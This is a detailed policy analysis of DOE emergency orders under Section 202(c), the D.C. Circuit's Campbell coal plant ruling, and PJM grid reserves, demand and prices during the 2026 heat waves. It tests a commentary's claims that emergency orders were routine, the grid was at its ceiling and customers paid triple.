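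The most difficult cases involve a significant shortage that is some way off but can be averted only by acting now. One of the judges asked about such a case at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026). The court's wording leaves some room here, because it requires only the action to be immediate. The department could still argue that it had an emergency if a plant was about to close for good, the closure would clearly leave the region short of power the following winter, and the state refused to act.

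### The critics and the case for discretion

The orders have critics among environmental lawyers and free-market economists. Well before the first retention order, *Energy Emergencies vs. Manufactured Crises* (Peskoe and Jacobs, 2019) argued that federal emergency powers over energy are narrow and that Congress designed them for specific kinds of threat. *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis and Jones, 2026), in The Regulatory Review, makes the more practical objection that NERC's assessments describe risk across a whole region, so that states and grid operators can plan, and can't show that any particular plant is necessary. Danis also worked on a brief supporting the challengers, but the objection is sound, and it applies to any order for a single plant that rests only on a regional warning.

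The Niskanen Center, a think tank, argued in a joint brief with the economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee that the Campbell order disrupts the markets that keep the Midwest supplied. Companies decide which plants to build and close based on how much generation MISO says it needs. If the department can keep an old plant open at short notice, a company considering a new one has to allow for competition it can't foresee.

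Klass and Owen are more concerned with who holds the authority. During the First World War, arms production exhausted the electricity supply around Niagara Falls and Pittsburgh. The federal government intervened heavily, but mostly through agencies that Congress had authorized, and the emergency measures ended with the war. Klass and Owen contrast this with the present orders, which they see as part of a shift in authority from expert regulators to the president. Their wartime examples predate Section 202(c), so they are better evidence of how the country has governed electricity than of what the section means.

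The best case for broad discretion starts with the statute's wording. Congress required a request in Section 202(b) but not in 202(c), which suggests it wanted the Secretary to be able to act when states and utilities had not asked, or had made a mistake. Congress also listed shortages of facilities, fuel and water, which can build up slowly, and left the choice of response to the Secretary.

Timing also favors the government. Once a plant closes, its workers leave and its owner stops maintaining it, so if the Secretary waits for the shortage, the plant may no longer be able to help. *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed*, a post on the law blog Notice & Comment, notes that grid infrastructure takes so long to permit and build that the response to an emergency can itself be slow. If an order turns out to be a mistake, customers pay for it for 90 days, but letting a needed plant close could contribute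 to blackouts. A shortage can also spread across a grid shared by several states, while a state regulator answers to people in just one.

The government can also point to Campbell's output in June 2025 and to MISO's alerts on more than 40 of 69 days, both cited in the Department of Energy's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026). However, an alert is a precaution, and an available coal plant will often run because it is cheaper than the next plant MISO would call on. The department would need to show that MISO would have run short of power without Campbell.

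The case for discretion looks weak on the facts of Campbell. MISO is responsible for the whole region, not just Michigan, and it had approved the closure. The case would be stronger if a grid operator had warned against closing a plant and a state had gone ahead anyway.

### After the ruling

The decision did not close Campbell. The order the court vacated had expired in August 2025, and the judges could rule on it only because the department kept issuing new orders that would expire before a court could review them. The sixth order was in force on the day of the ruling. It ran from 17 August to 14 November 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026).

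The Department of Energy had also changed the causes it cited for the emergency. In its May 2026 order, it cited shortages of electricity and generating facilities, and "other causes". In the August version, *Order No. 202-26-39*, it added a sudden increase in demand and a shortage of transmission, which brought the list closer to the full one in the statute. Naming more causes would not by itself satisfy the court, which wanted details of the particular shortfall.

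On 26 October the department asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the three judges had wrongly read Section 202(c) as requiring deference to the states. West Virginia and 12 other states filed a brief in support a week later. They said the ruling limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", as Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling* reported. The Climate Litigation Database showed no decision on the request as of 10 November.

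Three days later the department issued a seventh order for Campbell. Walton (2026) reported in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* that environmental groups were considering their legal options and that Consumers Energy had spent more than $300 million keeping the plant open.

The ruling will probably affect the other retention orders. As of June, the D.C. Circuit was holding the other challenges until it decided Campbell, according to Jones Day. They include Earthjustice (2026), a petition over the Schahfer plant in Indiana. Tri-State, an electricity cooperative that co-owns the Craig plant in Colorado, has also sued, so at least one owner is contesting an order itself and not just who will pay for it. ClearView Energy Partners, a research firm, expected the losing side in Campbell to appeal to the Supreme Court.

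Congress could also settle the question by passing either of two bills that would change the statute. The No Big Fossil Bailouts on Your Power Bill Act, S. 4337, would allow the department to delay a plant's retirement only if the grid operator asked and nothing else could meet the emergency. The department would also have to consider the effect on customers' bills before extending an order. The Energy Bills Relief Act, H.R. 7977, would limit the department's authority to emergencies that already exist or will occur within six months. It would apply the 90-day limit to every order and require the department to disclose what compliance costs.

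The six-month rule would allow orders like those of July 2026 but not one based on a 2030 projection. It would also prevent the department from acting on a shortage seven months away, even if a plant that could avert it was about to close. Both bills will lapse in early January 2027 unless the current Congress passes them.

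## Whether emergency orders had become routine

Green's commentary in POWER Magazine depends on the claim that federal emergency powers had become "routine operating procedure" for PJM. "Routine" could mean that the orders were frequent, that PJM expected to need them, or that PJM depended on them to keep the power on. An operator could ask for an order before every heat wave and never use it, so frequent orders don't show that PJM depended on them.

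### How often the department issued orders

From 2000 to 1 October 2026, the Energy Department used Section 202(c) in response to 39 events, according to the Congressional Research Service. Sixteen began before 2025, nine in 2025 and 14 in the first nine months of 2026. No year from 2000 through 2024 had more than two new events, and 2009 to 2016 had none. The pace had begun to rise before 2025, with eight events from 2020 through 2024, all hurricanes, heat waves or winter storms. For the period before 2000, one compilation lists 29 uses, 22 of them connected with the Second World War.

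The increases in 2025 and 2026 came from different kinds of events. Six of the nine events in 2025 were retention orders. In 2026, the only new plant to get one was Stanton in Florida. Grid operators or utilities asked for help in the other 13 events, ten of which were heat waves.

Orders far outnumber events. The Congressional Research Service's table counts Winter Storm Fern, in January 2026, as one event, but the storm led to 20 orders, including five extensions. POWER Magazine's *DOE has issued more than 40 Section 202(c) emergency orders* (2026) lists the recipients, including grid operators in Texas, New England and New York and several utilities in the Carolinas and Florida. PJM received four orders: an emissions waiver, a backup-generation order and an extension of each.

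Renewals add to the number of orders, since keeping one plant open for a year takes about four 90-day orders. The Department of Energy's *2026 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2026) lists 64 orders and renewals up to 1 October, compared with 14 new events.

The event count is also inconsistent. It treats Fern as one event across many grids but counts a heat wave separately for each grid operator. The heat at the start of July appears twice, once for PJM and once for Duke Energy, the main utility in the Carolinas. The heat at the start of September also appears twice. Merging those pairs would reduce the 2026 total to 12, still six times the highest figure for any year before 2025.

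Green is right that the department issued "dozens" of orders. It had issued 52 orders and renewals in 2026 by the day the commentary came out. Thirteen were retention orders, six were renewals for Puerto Rico's utility, and 31 were for the winter storm or heat waves. "Dozens" is therefore accurate even for weather emergencies alone, though 20 of those 31 orders were for one storm.

Calling the intervention the "third" for PJM is correct if it refers to the third weather event for which PJM sought help across its region, after the January storm and a hot week in May. That count excludes two renewals for the Eddystone plant and a new order for the Wagner plant. A fourth weather event, in mid-July, had also occurred by publication. Green mentions a request that was still pending, which matches the situation on 13 July, so Green probably wrote that passage about four weeks before it was published.

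EPRINC describes the waiver of 30 June as the department's third emergency order of 2026, but the department had already issued 40. Torres correctly counts three backup-generation orders for PJM by early July, but wrongly says that PJM had not paired one with an emissions waiver earlier that year; it had done so in January.

These are the orders that covered PJM's whole region in 2026, up to 13 November:

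| In force | PJM asked | Department granted | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January to 2 February | Not listed | 25 and 26 January | Emissions waiver and backup generation |
| 18 to 20 May | 17 May | 18 May | Backup generation only |
| 1 to 7 July | 27 and 29 June | 30 June | Emissions waiver (to 6 July) and backup generation |
| 15 to 21 July | 13 July | 14 July | Both, in one order |
| 1 to 8 September | 1 September | 1 September | Both, in one order |
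| 17 and 18 September | 16 September | 17 September | Both, in one order |
| 13 to 16 October | 11 October | 12 October | Both, in one order |

PJM therefore had regional emergency powers on about 40 days, or one day in eight. The Congressional Research Service's table lists only one earlier emergency for the whole PJM region, Winter Storm Elliott in 2022. The orders were frequent by peacetime standards when Green wrote, and PJM received three more in the next ten weeks.

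### Whether PJM expected to need them

PJM usually requested emergency orders a few days before the worst conditions. It made its May request two days before demand peaked on 19 May. It requested the backup-generation order five days before the record of 2 July, and the mid-July order two days before that heat wave's peak. On 2 July, it asked to extend the waiver, citing "forecasts of continuing hot weather conditions" (Bryson, 2026, *Request for Extension of Existing Emergency Order 202-26-32*).

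Some requests came much later. On 1 September PJM asked for an order, received it and served a peak of about 152,500 megawatts. The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid across much of the central United States, got its first order of the summer on 20 July. The order took effect at once, during what the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Secures Grid Amid Period of Hot Weather* (2026) called the region's "energy emergency". A second order, covering 17 states, followed on 26 July, and the department extended it to 10 August. In the Carolinas, Duke got a waiver on 11 June that began at 4 p.m. that day, and further orders in July and September.

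Asking two days ahead mostly shows that PJM acts on weather forecasts. It would be a stronger sign of routine if PJM had gone into the summer expecting to need federal help, but its outlook for summer 2026 doesn't suggest that. The Pennsylvania radio station WDAD reported that PJM forecast a 26% reserve, above the standard of 18.6%. *Why a Calmer Summer Outlook Hasn’t Settled the Capacity Question* (Larson, 2026) reports that NERC also saw no high-risk regions for the summer.

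The outlook underestimated demand. PJM estimates that the July peak was almost 12,000 megawatts above the 156,400 it had expected. But PJM also had a hot-weather forecast of 169,126 megawatts, a level that demand should exceed in only one year in ten, and Hanson notes that the peak came within a gigawatt of it. Because July was an extreme that PJM had considered, it is weak evidence that ordinary summers need emergency orders.

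May and October are better evidence. Plant owners do most of their maintenance in spring and fall, when demand is normally low, so an unseasonably warm week can leave a grid short of power even when demand is well below a record. The May peak was 136,222 megawatts, about 26,000 below July's. PJM still expected less than 5,800 megawatts of reserves because so many plants were out, according to PA Environment Daily's *US Dept. Of Energy Grants PJM Request For Emergency Order* (2026), a blog summary of a Utility Dive story. In October the expected outages were about 62,000 megawatts, more than three times the amount unavailable at the July peak. *Emergency Alert Issued for Mid Atlantic Grid* (Sinclair, 2026) gives the October figure, quoting another blog.

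By then PJM was describing the problem as permanent. Its spokesperson, Jeff Shields, said that maintenance season would continue to present "risks that we formerly faced only in summer and winter" because there were too few mild weeks to do the work (Spiegel and Peifer, 2026, *D.C.'s power grid is under an emergency order. Should you worry?*). PJM can postpone some maintenance, but plants that miss it are more likely to break down in the next cold spell or heat wave. By October, then, PJM did seem to expect more emergencies, but Shields was speaking two months after Green's commentary.

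### Granted and used

The emissions waivers and the backup-generation orders have very different records of use.

PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for 31 January lists at least 11 units that ran on the January waiver that day, many of them diesel generators at the Conemaugh and Keystone coal plants in Pennsylvania. In early July the need faded quickly. PJM's *Daily Compliance Report* (2026) for 6 July lists only two units still using that month's waiver, one of them for a single hour.

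The mid-July heat wave was milder, with a peak of 159,021 megawatts, but the waiver got more use by capacity. Dajewski (2026), in *July Hot Weather Operations*, gives these totals, which can be set beside those for early July:

| | Early July | Mid-July |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity covered | 20.4 GW | 25.3 GW |
| Capacity that exceeded permit limits | 3.25 GW | 5.47 GW |
| Units that exceeded permit limits | 94 | 23 |
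| Hours above the limits | 1,107 | 692 |

In mid-July PJM went no higher than a level 1 alert, and Dajewski's list of emergency steps includes no calls for demand response. Hanson reports that PJM was steadily exporting 6 gigawatts to its western neighbor, MISO. That makes the waiver look less like a last resort. But MISO may have needed the power, and a plant near Washington can be essential even while PJM exports electricity from the other end of its territory. Like the early July figure, the 5.47 gigawatts is a total for the whole period, not the amount running on the waiver at once.

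The clearest case of growing dependence is Wagner Unit 4, an oil-fired unit in Maryland that probably sat idle for the first three months of its 2025 order. In summer 2026 PJM used up the unit's remaining permitted hours and asked the Department of Energy for more, saying it expected to keep needing the unit when demand was high. The department's *Energy Secretary Acts to Protect Mid-Atlantic Grid* (2026) announced the renewal on 19 August. The unit was running again under the renewed order by 3 September, according to PJM's *Compliance Report re: Wagner Unit 4* (2026).

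PJM did not use its authority over backup generators in July and doesn't appear to have used it in May, though it may have come close. In a June presentation to PJM members, Dajewski (2026) listed among May's challenges that the backup-generation order "would have been necessary", which implies PJM managed without it. In October, Dominion said that none of the data centers it serves had switched to backup power because of the order, Spiegel and Peifer reported.

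"Operating procedure" is therefore a reasonable description of the waivers, at least for a few dozen generating units. It doesn't fit the backup-generation orders, which PJM requested on every occasion in the table but had apparently not used by the end of July.

### Thin margins, a willing government or cheap insurance

The reading closest to Green's is that frequent orders are a sign that the grid has too little spare capacity. Torres wrote in July that three orders in six months were "a pattern, not a coincidence", and that PJM's margins had become so thin that ordinary hot or cold weeks could bring it close to an emergency. PJM's staff said much the same about May. Dajewski told members that risk was "materializing in outage season as system reserves continue to decline", and that limits on the lines into the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas were making PJM rely more on emergency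 procedures. This reading explains the May and October orders well, because demand was far below the record both times.

Another possibility is that government policy changed more than the grid did. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, the first day of his new term. The department has cited the declaration when announcing orders, although the Secretary must still make a separate finding under Section 202(c) for each one. In April 2025, Executive Order 14262 directed the department to "streamline, systemize, and expedite" emergency orders when a grid operator forecasts that it will have to interrupt supply to prevent a complete grid failure. It also called for a common method of measuring whether regions have enough power, and for a protocol for using Section 202(c) and other powers to keep critical plants from closing.

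That July the department published its reliability report, the source of the projected shortages for 2030. The projections use 12 years of past weather and assume 209 gigawatts of new plants, those in advanced development in 2024. The department has since cited the projections in retention orders for plants in Indiana and Pennsylvania. But the projections can't show that PJM was short of power on a May afternoon in 2026.

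This reading fits 2025 very well, because most of that year's events were retention orders that the department issued on its own initiative. *The President and the Power Grid* describes a "sharp discontinuity" with earlier administrations and cites the coal plants as its main evidence. The argument for 2026 is less direct, because the department did not require PJM, SPP or Duke to apply, though it did make applying more attractive. In January the Energy Secretary offered grid operators a new kind of order, and the department then granted PJM's requests within three days, sometimes on the same day.

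Grid operators might also ask for emergency orders because asking takes little effort. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Hot Weather Operations Update* (2026) called PJM's September order a "proactive" measure, to use "if required at all". A report on the January storm, quoted by the Delaware newspaper Cape Gazette, says PJM needed access to all available generation "to be prepared for the potential and actual impact". An unused waiver requires some paperwork, while going without one in a crisis could lead to blackouts, so a careful operator would ask even if it thought it probably wouldn't need help.

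The insurance argument fits the unused backup-generation orders better than it fits the case of Wagner Unit 4, which ran out of permitted hours. It doesn't fit retention orders at all, because they cost money whether or not the grid needs the plant. Howland (2026) reports in *DOE emergency orders are incurring additional costs. What are the benefits?* that the Sierra Club, which opposes retention orders, estimates their cost at about $550 million a year. Howland also found that some of the plants ran when grid conditions were tight and may have helped.

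### Evidence that could separate the readings

The best available comparison is with June 2025. PJM's metered demand reached about 160,200 megawatts that month, higher than in mid-July 2026. Torres puts operating reserves at 4,100 megawatts on 24 June 2025, below the 5,091 megawatts on 2 July 2026. Duke got an emergency waiver for the June 2025 heat wave, but the Department of Energy's *2025 DOE 202(c) Orders* (2025) lists no heat order for PJM. If thin margins alone explained PJM's requests in 2026, it should have asked for an order in June 2025 too.

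PJM seems to request emergency orders sooner than it used to, which suggests either that the government is willing to grant them or that PJM sees them as a precaution with little downside. But this comparison covers only two summers, and PJM decides based on forecasts, so it may have expected larger reserves in June 2025 than it had. Comparing the reserves PJM forecast before each heat wave or cold spell since about 2020, including those for which it made no request, would show whether its threshold has changed.

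Texas's experience also suggests that high demand alone isn't enough to prompt an emergency order. Its grid set a demand record in summer 2026 too, according to an E&E News story excerpted by the campaign group Evergreen Action, but the department's list has no order for Texas that summer. Texas may have had more power to spare, or its grid operator may have been less inclined to request an order.

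A record of refused requests would be needed to tell whether the government became more willing to issue orders or operators simply saw little downside to requesting them as a precaution. The department publishes the orders it issues but not the requests it rejects or discourages, so it is unclear whether approval was harder to get before 2025. If it was, some of the increase in 2026 comes from operators requesting help they would previously have assumed they couldn't get.

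The most useful figure for judging dependence on the waiver would be PJM's hourly reserves without the output that only the waiver allowed. The waiver was a precaution if those reserves would still have met the requirement, but PJM needed it if they would have fallen well short. PJM's public reviews of July don't include the hourly output needed to calculate this.

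## Whether the grid was running at its ceiling

Green's commentary in POWER Magazine goes straight from the emergency orders to the claim that the grid "is operating at its ceiling". That could mean that PJM had no more generation to call on, couldn't deliver the generation it had to where it was needed, or had no emergency steps left before cutting off ordinary customers. A grid can reach one of these limits without reaching the others. Of the three, PJM came closest to the delivery limit on 2 July, in the area around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia.

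### PJM's emergency steps

PJM's emergency operations manual (2026) lists ten steps for a supply shortage, roughly in the order its dispatchers would take them. Several correspond to a level of Energy Emergency Alert. At level 1, a grid operator has committed all its available resources and is worried about keeping enough in reserve. At level 2, it can no longer meet all the demand it expected and is using its emergency plans, but it still has the minimum reserves. At level 3, it no longer has those reserves, and power cuts to ordinary customers are imminent or under way.

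The table compares the steps with PJM's log for the two days. "Local version" means a similar step that PJM takes to protect overloaded lines in one area, under a separate part of the manual.

| Step | EEA level | 2 July | 3 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, a day or more ahead | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 1. Pre-emergency demand response | None | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Emergency demand response | 2 | Yes | Yes |
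| 3. Warning that ten-minute reserves are short | None | No | No |
| 4. Maximum generation emergency | None | East and south only | Local version |
| 5. Warning of a voltage reduction | None | No | No |
| 6. Utilities switch off nonessential power in their own buildings | None | No | No |
| 7. Deploy all resources | 2 | Local version | No |
| 8. Warning of cuts to customers | 3 | No | No |
| 9. Voltage reduction | 2 or 3 | No | No |
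| 10. Cuts to customers | 3 | No | No |

PJM was at level 2 for four hours on 2 July and for nearly seven on 3 July, and it never declared level 3. Using large customers' backup generators is not one of the ten steps, but the manual lets PJM apply for a federal order to use them after step 7 or alongside the later steps. The Department of Energy's September order allows their use as a last resort just before or during level 3. In July PJM only warned that it might use them.

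PJM's position was less comfortable than the number of unused steps suggests. Dispatchers can skip steps or change their order, and some of the unused ones would have achieved little. One of these is a voltage reduction, in which utilities lower the voltage on their local lines, usually by 5%, so that equipment draws less power. PJM notes that recent tests cut demand by only 0.7%. On 2 July that would have been about 1,100 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

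The alert level is also an imperfect guide. PJM declares level 2 whenever it calls emergency demand response, but 97% of demand response was in the pre-emergency class in a capacity chart that PJM (2026) showed its members in May. If that was still true on 2 July, the emergency call that took PJM to level 2 added less than 200 megawatts.

PJM revised its manual on 24 June, a week before the heat wave, to state that local steps taken to protect lines don't trigger an alert. Level 2 therefore describes supply across PJM's whole region, not how close Washington or northern Virginia came to local power cuts.

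### What the reserve figure counts

Green's statement that reserves "roughly halved in a single day", to about 5,100 megawatts, matches the data Torres published on 2 July. Those data show operating reserves falling from 10,996 megawatts on 1 July to 5,091 the next day. Torres wrote before demand peaked at 17:55, so the lower figure does not measure what PJM had left at the peak.

By the same measure, the grid was tighter on 24 June 2025, when reserves were about 4,100 megawatts even though peak demand was about 4,600 megawatts lower. If reserves of 5,091 megawatts meant the grid was at its ceiling, PJM had already passed that ceiling a year earlier. Yet *Hot Weather Operations* (Hatch 2025), PJM's review of the June 2025 heat wave, listed "sufficient reserve margins" among the successes.

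Torres doesn't define the series. PJM's manual defines operating reserves as generation and demand cuts available within 30 minutes. If Yes Energy tracks the same thing, the natural comparison is with the 30-minute reserve that PJM aims to schedule a day ahead. PJM sets this target as a percentage of forecast peak demand, based on how far its past forecasts fell short and how often plants failed after it made its schedule. The May chart puts the target at 7,400 megawatts for an extreme summer peak. If so, reserves on 2 July were about 2,300 megawatts below target, with about 5,100 megawatts still available.

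Shortage pricing is more direct evidence of conditions that day. PJM's software raises energy prices when reserves fall below the real-time requirement, which is separate from the day-ahead target. PJM's *Markets Report* (2026) records 41 five-minute intervals of shortage pricing in July, or just under three and a half hours in total. The previous month's edition (PJM, 2026) records eight in June.

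About half of the July intervals came in the first heat wave, during shortages on 1 July, in the late morning of 2 July, and for about 20 minutes on 5 July. In a review of operations in early August, PJM (2026) lists no shortages at the time of the record.

PJM's rule on supplier penalties supports this. When a regional maximum generation emergency coincides with a shortage of primary reserves (those available within ten minutes), PJM starts a period in which suppliers face penalties for failing to deliver. The emergency on 2 July ran from 17:18 to 20:40, and Baker reports no penalty periods, so PJM appears to have kept its required ten-minute reserves through the peak, at least in the areas the emergency covered.

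### How large a failure the reserves could have covered

PJM's log records three large failures on neighboring grids that week: 816 megawatts at the Oswego plant in New York, 900 at the Bruce nuclear plant in Ontario, and 1,200 when New York lost a transmission link at Astoria. The three add up to 2,916 megawatts. If PJM really had 5,091 megawatts of reserves at the peak and could have delivered all of it in time to wherever a plant failed, it could have covered failures of all three sizes at once with 2,175 megawatts to spare.

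The reserves could also have covered four failures of 1,200 megawatts, but the fourth would have left PJM in serious trouble. Under its manual, PJM warns of cuts to customers and declares level 3 when its primary reserves are smaller than the largest generator running and it has no other way to increase them. If the largest generator were 1,200 megawatts, PJM would not reach that point after three failures, which would leave 1,491 megawatts, but it could after a fourth, which would leave 291. PJM would still be supplying everyone, but one more failure could force it to cut customers off.

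The events of 5 July suggest that this example is too generous. The worst of the heat had passed, but PJM ran short of primary reserves after losing about 2,400 megawatts, less than half of 5,091. PJM may have been holding less in reserve that Sunday. Speed also matters, because a plant that takes 30 minutes to start can't help in the first ten. An overloaded line may also have kept some reserves from reaching the area that needed them. The 5,091 megawatts is best treated as an upper limit on the failures PJM could have covered.

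### Whether PJM had more generation

PJM had little capacity left to bring back from maintenance. Torres found that an average of about 34,700 megawatts of PJM's capacity is offline each day, but only 15,596 was offline on 1 July. Torres took this as a sign that the maintenance recall had worked, and warned that it left little room if even one large unit failed. Several units failed the next day, and PJM's head of dispatch later said the grid operator had used every available generator.

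PJM's chart from May shows how it expected to meet demand on such a day. It started with 180.2 gigawatts of capacity, subtracted 12.8 for outages and 1.5 for firm exports, and added 7.8 of demand response. That left 173.7 gigawatts to meet an extreme demand of 169.1. The remaining 4.6 gigawatts was 2.8 short of the reserve target, so PJM knew before the summer that it could meet extreme demand only by letting its reserves fall below target.

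On the actual day, outages were about 5.6 gigawatts higher than in that plan, and the expected demand response was 1.7 gigawatts lower. With the actual figures, the same calculation gives about 166.4 gigawatts of supply against 168.2 of demand, which would have meant blackouts. PJM must therefore have had at least about 1.8 gigawatts that the chart didn't count, and more if it also kept its required reserves. Wind and solar are the most likely source, because together they supplied about 13.7 gigawatts at the peak. A version of the chart with little sun and no wind leaves supply only 0.7 gigawatts above demand, even with the usual outages, so an equally hot day with cloud and no wind could have been much more dangerous.

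PJM declared the maximum generation emergency only in the east and south, which also suggests that it had not run out of generation. Under its manual, PJM leaves an area out of a maximum generation alert if the area's extra power couldn't be delivered, so plants farther west may have had some emergency output that PJM never ordered.

The second sign is the cost of emergency energy. The *Market Monitor Report* (2026) from Monitoring Analytics, the independent body that reports on costs and competition in PJM, shows about $20 million of these costs in January and February and almost none in July. PJM seems to have relied on emergency purchases during the winter but not during the record heat.

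### The limit on delivery

The case that the grid was running at its ceiling is much stronger around Baltimore, Washington and Virginia. PJM had no more local generation to call on there once it had issued its "Deploy All Resources" order on 2 July. The manual describes the regional version of this order as a response to sudden failures that might otherwise require voltage reductions or power cuts.

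Prices over the first half of 2026 also suggest that transmission lines were a bigger problem than total supply. When flow on a line exceeds its limit and no plant can relieve it, PJM applies a penalty that raises prices in the area. According to Monitoring Analytics, these penalties added $14.75 per megawatt-hour to the average real-time price, up from $5.32 a year earlier. Reserve shortages added $0.66, down from $1.90.

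Violations on PJM's long-distance 500-kilovolt lines rose from 1,865 to 8,920 five-minute market intervals. But most came during January's winter storm, and in 95% of cases PJM had lowered the limit in its software, typically by 5%. A line at 96% of its rating could therefore count as violating its limit. The monitor argues that PJM shouldn't do this without much better analysis.

Some of the apparent ceiling on delivery is therefore a safety margin that PJM chose. This margin probably does not explain everything that happened on 2 July, when PJM was also managing the risk that losing one line would make the voltage collapse. A lower limit in the software can raise prices even when the grid is in no physical danger, but PJM would have little reason to order every local plant to full output unless it was worried about keeping the area supplied.

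### The July 2026 capacity auction

On 14 July, as the second heat wave was starting, PJM announced the results of its capacity auction for June 2028 to May 2029. The price was $325 per megawatt-day, the maximum FERC allowed. Including the supply that some utilities arrange for themselves, PJM secured 149,182 megawatts, 6,831 below its requirement. These totals count each plant at the output PJM expects from it when the grid is under stress, so they are lower than the plants' full capacity.

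The price cap accounts for only a small part of the shortfall. PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that suppliers offered about 1,277 megawatts more than PJM bought. Even if PJM had accepted every offer, it would have been about 5,550 megawatts short. However, PJM says the cap can discourage investment, so a higher cap might have attracted more offers. New plants and upgrades contributed only 525 megawatts.

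The same report gives the reserve margins from earlier auctions. A reserve margin is the percentage by which capacity exceeds forecast peak demand. The target is the margin PJM needs to limit shortages that cut off customers to an average of one day in ten years.

| Year beginning in June | Price per megawatt-day | Target margin | Margin secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $76.53 | 15.5% | 23.3% |
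| 2022 | $50.00 | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| 2024 | $28.92 | 17.7% | 20.4% |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 17.8% | 18.5% |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 18.6% | 18.9% |
| 2027 | $333.44 | 20.0% | 14.9% |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 20.0% | 14.7% |

In 2025, PJM changed how it calculates these margins, so the older figures aren't strictly comparable. But the surplus had almost disappeared by the year that includes July 2026, and the next two years are well below target. The trend supports Green's general concern about the grid.

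But the shortfall is for 2028, and Green's claim is about July 2026, for which PJM had just met its target. PJM also has time to buy more capacity. Jaffe (2026), in *Facing economic, capacity, and regulatory pressures, PJM offers new policies*, reported plans for a separate auction starting in September to fill the gap. PJM says the shortfall would mean smaller reserves and more risk in 2028, but not necessarily that it will be unable to supply everyone. But Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said the current system "doesn't work to bring online new capacity", as quoted by Howland (2026) in *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*.

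### The forecasts for summer 2026

NERC's summer assessment named no high-risk regions. According to Utility Dive, it put parts of New England and the Northwest, a local area in West Texas, and Saskatchewan at elevated risk in extreme heat, but not PJM. FERC's summer assessment (2026) found resources and reserves adequate everywhere under normal conditions.

FERC's finding shows little about 2 July, when conditions were far from normal. NERC's finding is more relevant because it considered extreme heat. But PJM's own chart already showed reserves below target in an extreme case, so the outlook was less reassuring than PJM's absence from NERC's list suggests. Foley & Lardner's *The Power Grid Passed Its Report Card* (2026) reports that NERC's director of reliability assessments also cautioned that the improved results "shouldn't be interpreted as saying that overall reliability risk is declining".

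On 2 July, PJM faced demand close to the level it forecasts for one year in ten, and outages were over 40% above their usual level for a summer peak, but it didn't cut off any ordinary customers. That is a good result for a grid whose design standard allows occasional cuts.

### A limit or a working plan

Using emergency tools doesn't by itself show that a grid is at its limit. PJM pays some customers in advance to cut their power use when asked, and it counts this demand response as supply in its plans. In May, PJM's *Summer Outlook 2026* (2026) said PJM might call on these customers at times of peak demand, as it had the previous summer. Calling on them on the hottest day on record was consistent with that plan. Building enough plants to avoid using demand response would cost more, and those plants would sit idle for most of the year.

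The federal orders are harder to describe as part of PJM's plan, because PJM needs the Energy Secretary's permission each time. But the manual that took effect on 24 June lists applying for a backup-generation order among PJM's options, and a new attachment covers how to use the generators. In this narrow sense, Green is right that federal emergency powers had become "operating procedure".

The same revision includes a warning that plant retirements and growing demand may leave PJM short of reserves even when the forecast isn't hot or cold enough for a weather alert. That is a more worrying sign than anything PJM did on 2 July, because a plan meant for extreme days is working much less well if PJM needs it in ordinary weeks.

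The hot spell in May 2026 came close to the second case, even though demand was far below July's peak. Dajewski told PJM's members that if the Baltimore, Washington and Dominion areas had lost one large generator or a critical part of the transmission network, PJM would have had to use the backup-generation order. "Operating at its ceiling" therefore fairly described those areas in May.

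## The price comparison behind "paid triple"

Green's commentary in POWER Magazine gives no source for the claim that customers "paid triple". The claim seems to rest on Green's earlier statement that day-ahead prices of more than $2,000 per megawatt-hour were "roughly triple a comparable peak a year earlier". Green doesn't say which peak this was or what power cost then.

The figure matches a comparison that Torres published on 2 July. The highest day-ahead price for that day at PJM's Western Hub was $1,222.75, 2.7 times the high of $450.37 for 24 June 2025. Traders use the Western Hub price, an average over a fixed group of locations, as a benchmark for the region.

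Torres's post has several other figures that Green uses, including the $2,000 prices. Green may well have used the post, but the match isn't proof, because prices averaged across PJM give much the same answer. The day-ahead price for the July peak was $1,220, according to Modo Energy's *PJM in July 2026* (2026), an analysis of what batteries could earn on the grid. Ciabattoni and Chmielewski (2025), who manage PJM's day-ahead and real-time markets, give $404 as the highest day-ahead hour of the June 2025 heat wave in *Hot Weather Markets Review*. The ratio between those two prices is 3.0, and anyone with PJM's data could have calculated it.

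Green applies the tripling to the $2,000 prices, which is probably a mistake. Those prices came from other places on the grid, where the increase was likely larger. Ciabattoni and Chmielewski report that congestion played little part in the day-ahead market in June 2025. Most places would therefore have had prices fairly close to $404, and $2,000 is about five times that.

### How the ratio depends on the measure

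The table compares the two heat waves on several measures, in dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Measure | June 2025 | July 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest day-ahead hour, Western Hub | $450.37 | $1,222.75 | 2.7 |
| Highest day-ahead hour, all of PJM | $404 | $1,220 | 3.0 |
| Day-ahead on-peak average, Western Hub | About $230 | $479.27 | 2.1 |
| Highest real-time hour, all of PJM | $1,838 | About $1,870 | 1.0 |
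| Real-time average over three days, all of PJM | No matching figure | $348 | Probably below 3 |
| Real-time average for the whole month, all of PJM | $68 | $102 | 1.5 |

The on-peak average covers the 16 busiest hours of a working day, so one extreme hour affects it much less. Micek reported $479.27 for 2 July, a record for the summer season but well below the $890.01 the hub reached in January 2026. The 2025 figure is less exact because it is the price at which power was trading on 23 June, as reported by S&P Global, not the average that PJM's market later produced. On the same day, BOE Report (2025), an energy news site, put the next-day price at around $211, which would make the ratio 2.3.

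The ratio also depends on which day in June 2025 is used. Metered demand peaked on the 23rd, but the day-ahead price was higher on the 24th, probably because forecasts for that day reached 162 gigawatts, according to Grid Status' *Early Season Heat Stressed The Eastern Interconnection*. The July 2026 price was 4.2 times the highest hourly day-ahead price on 23 June, which was $289.

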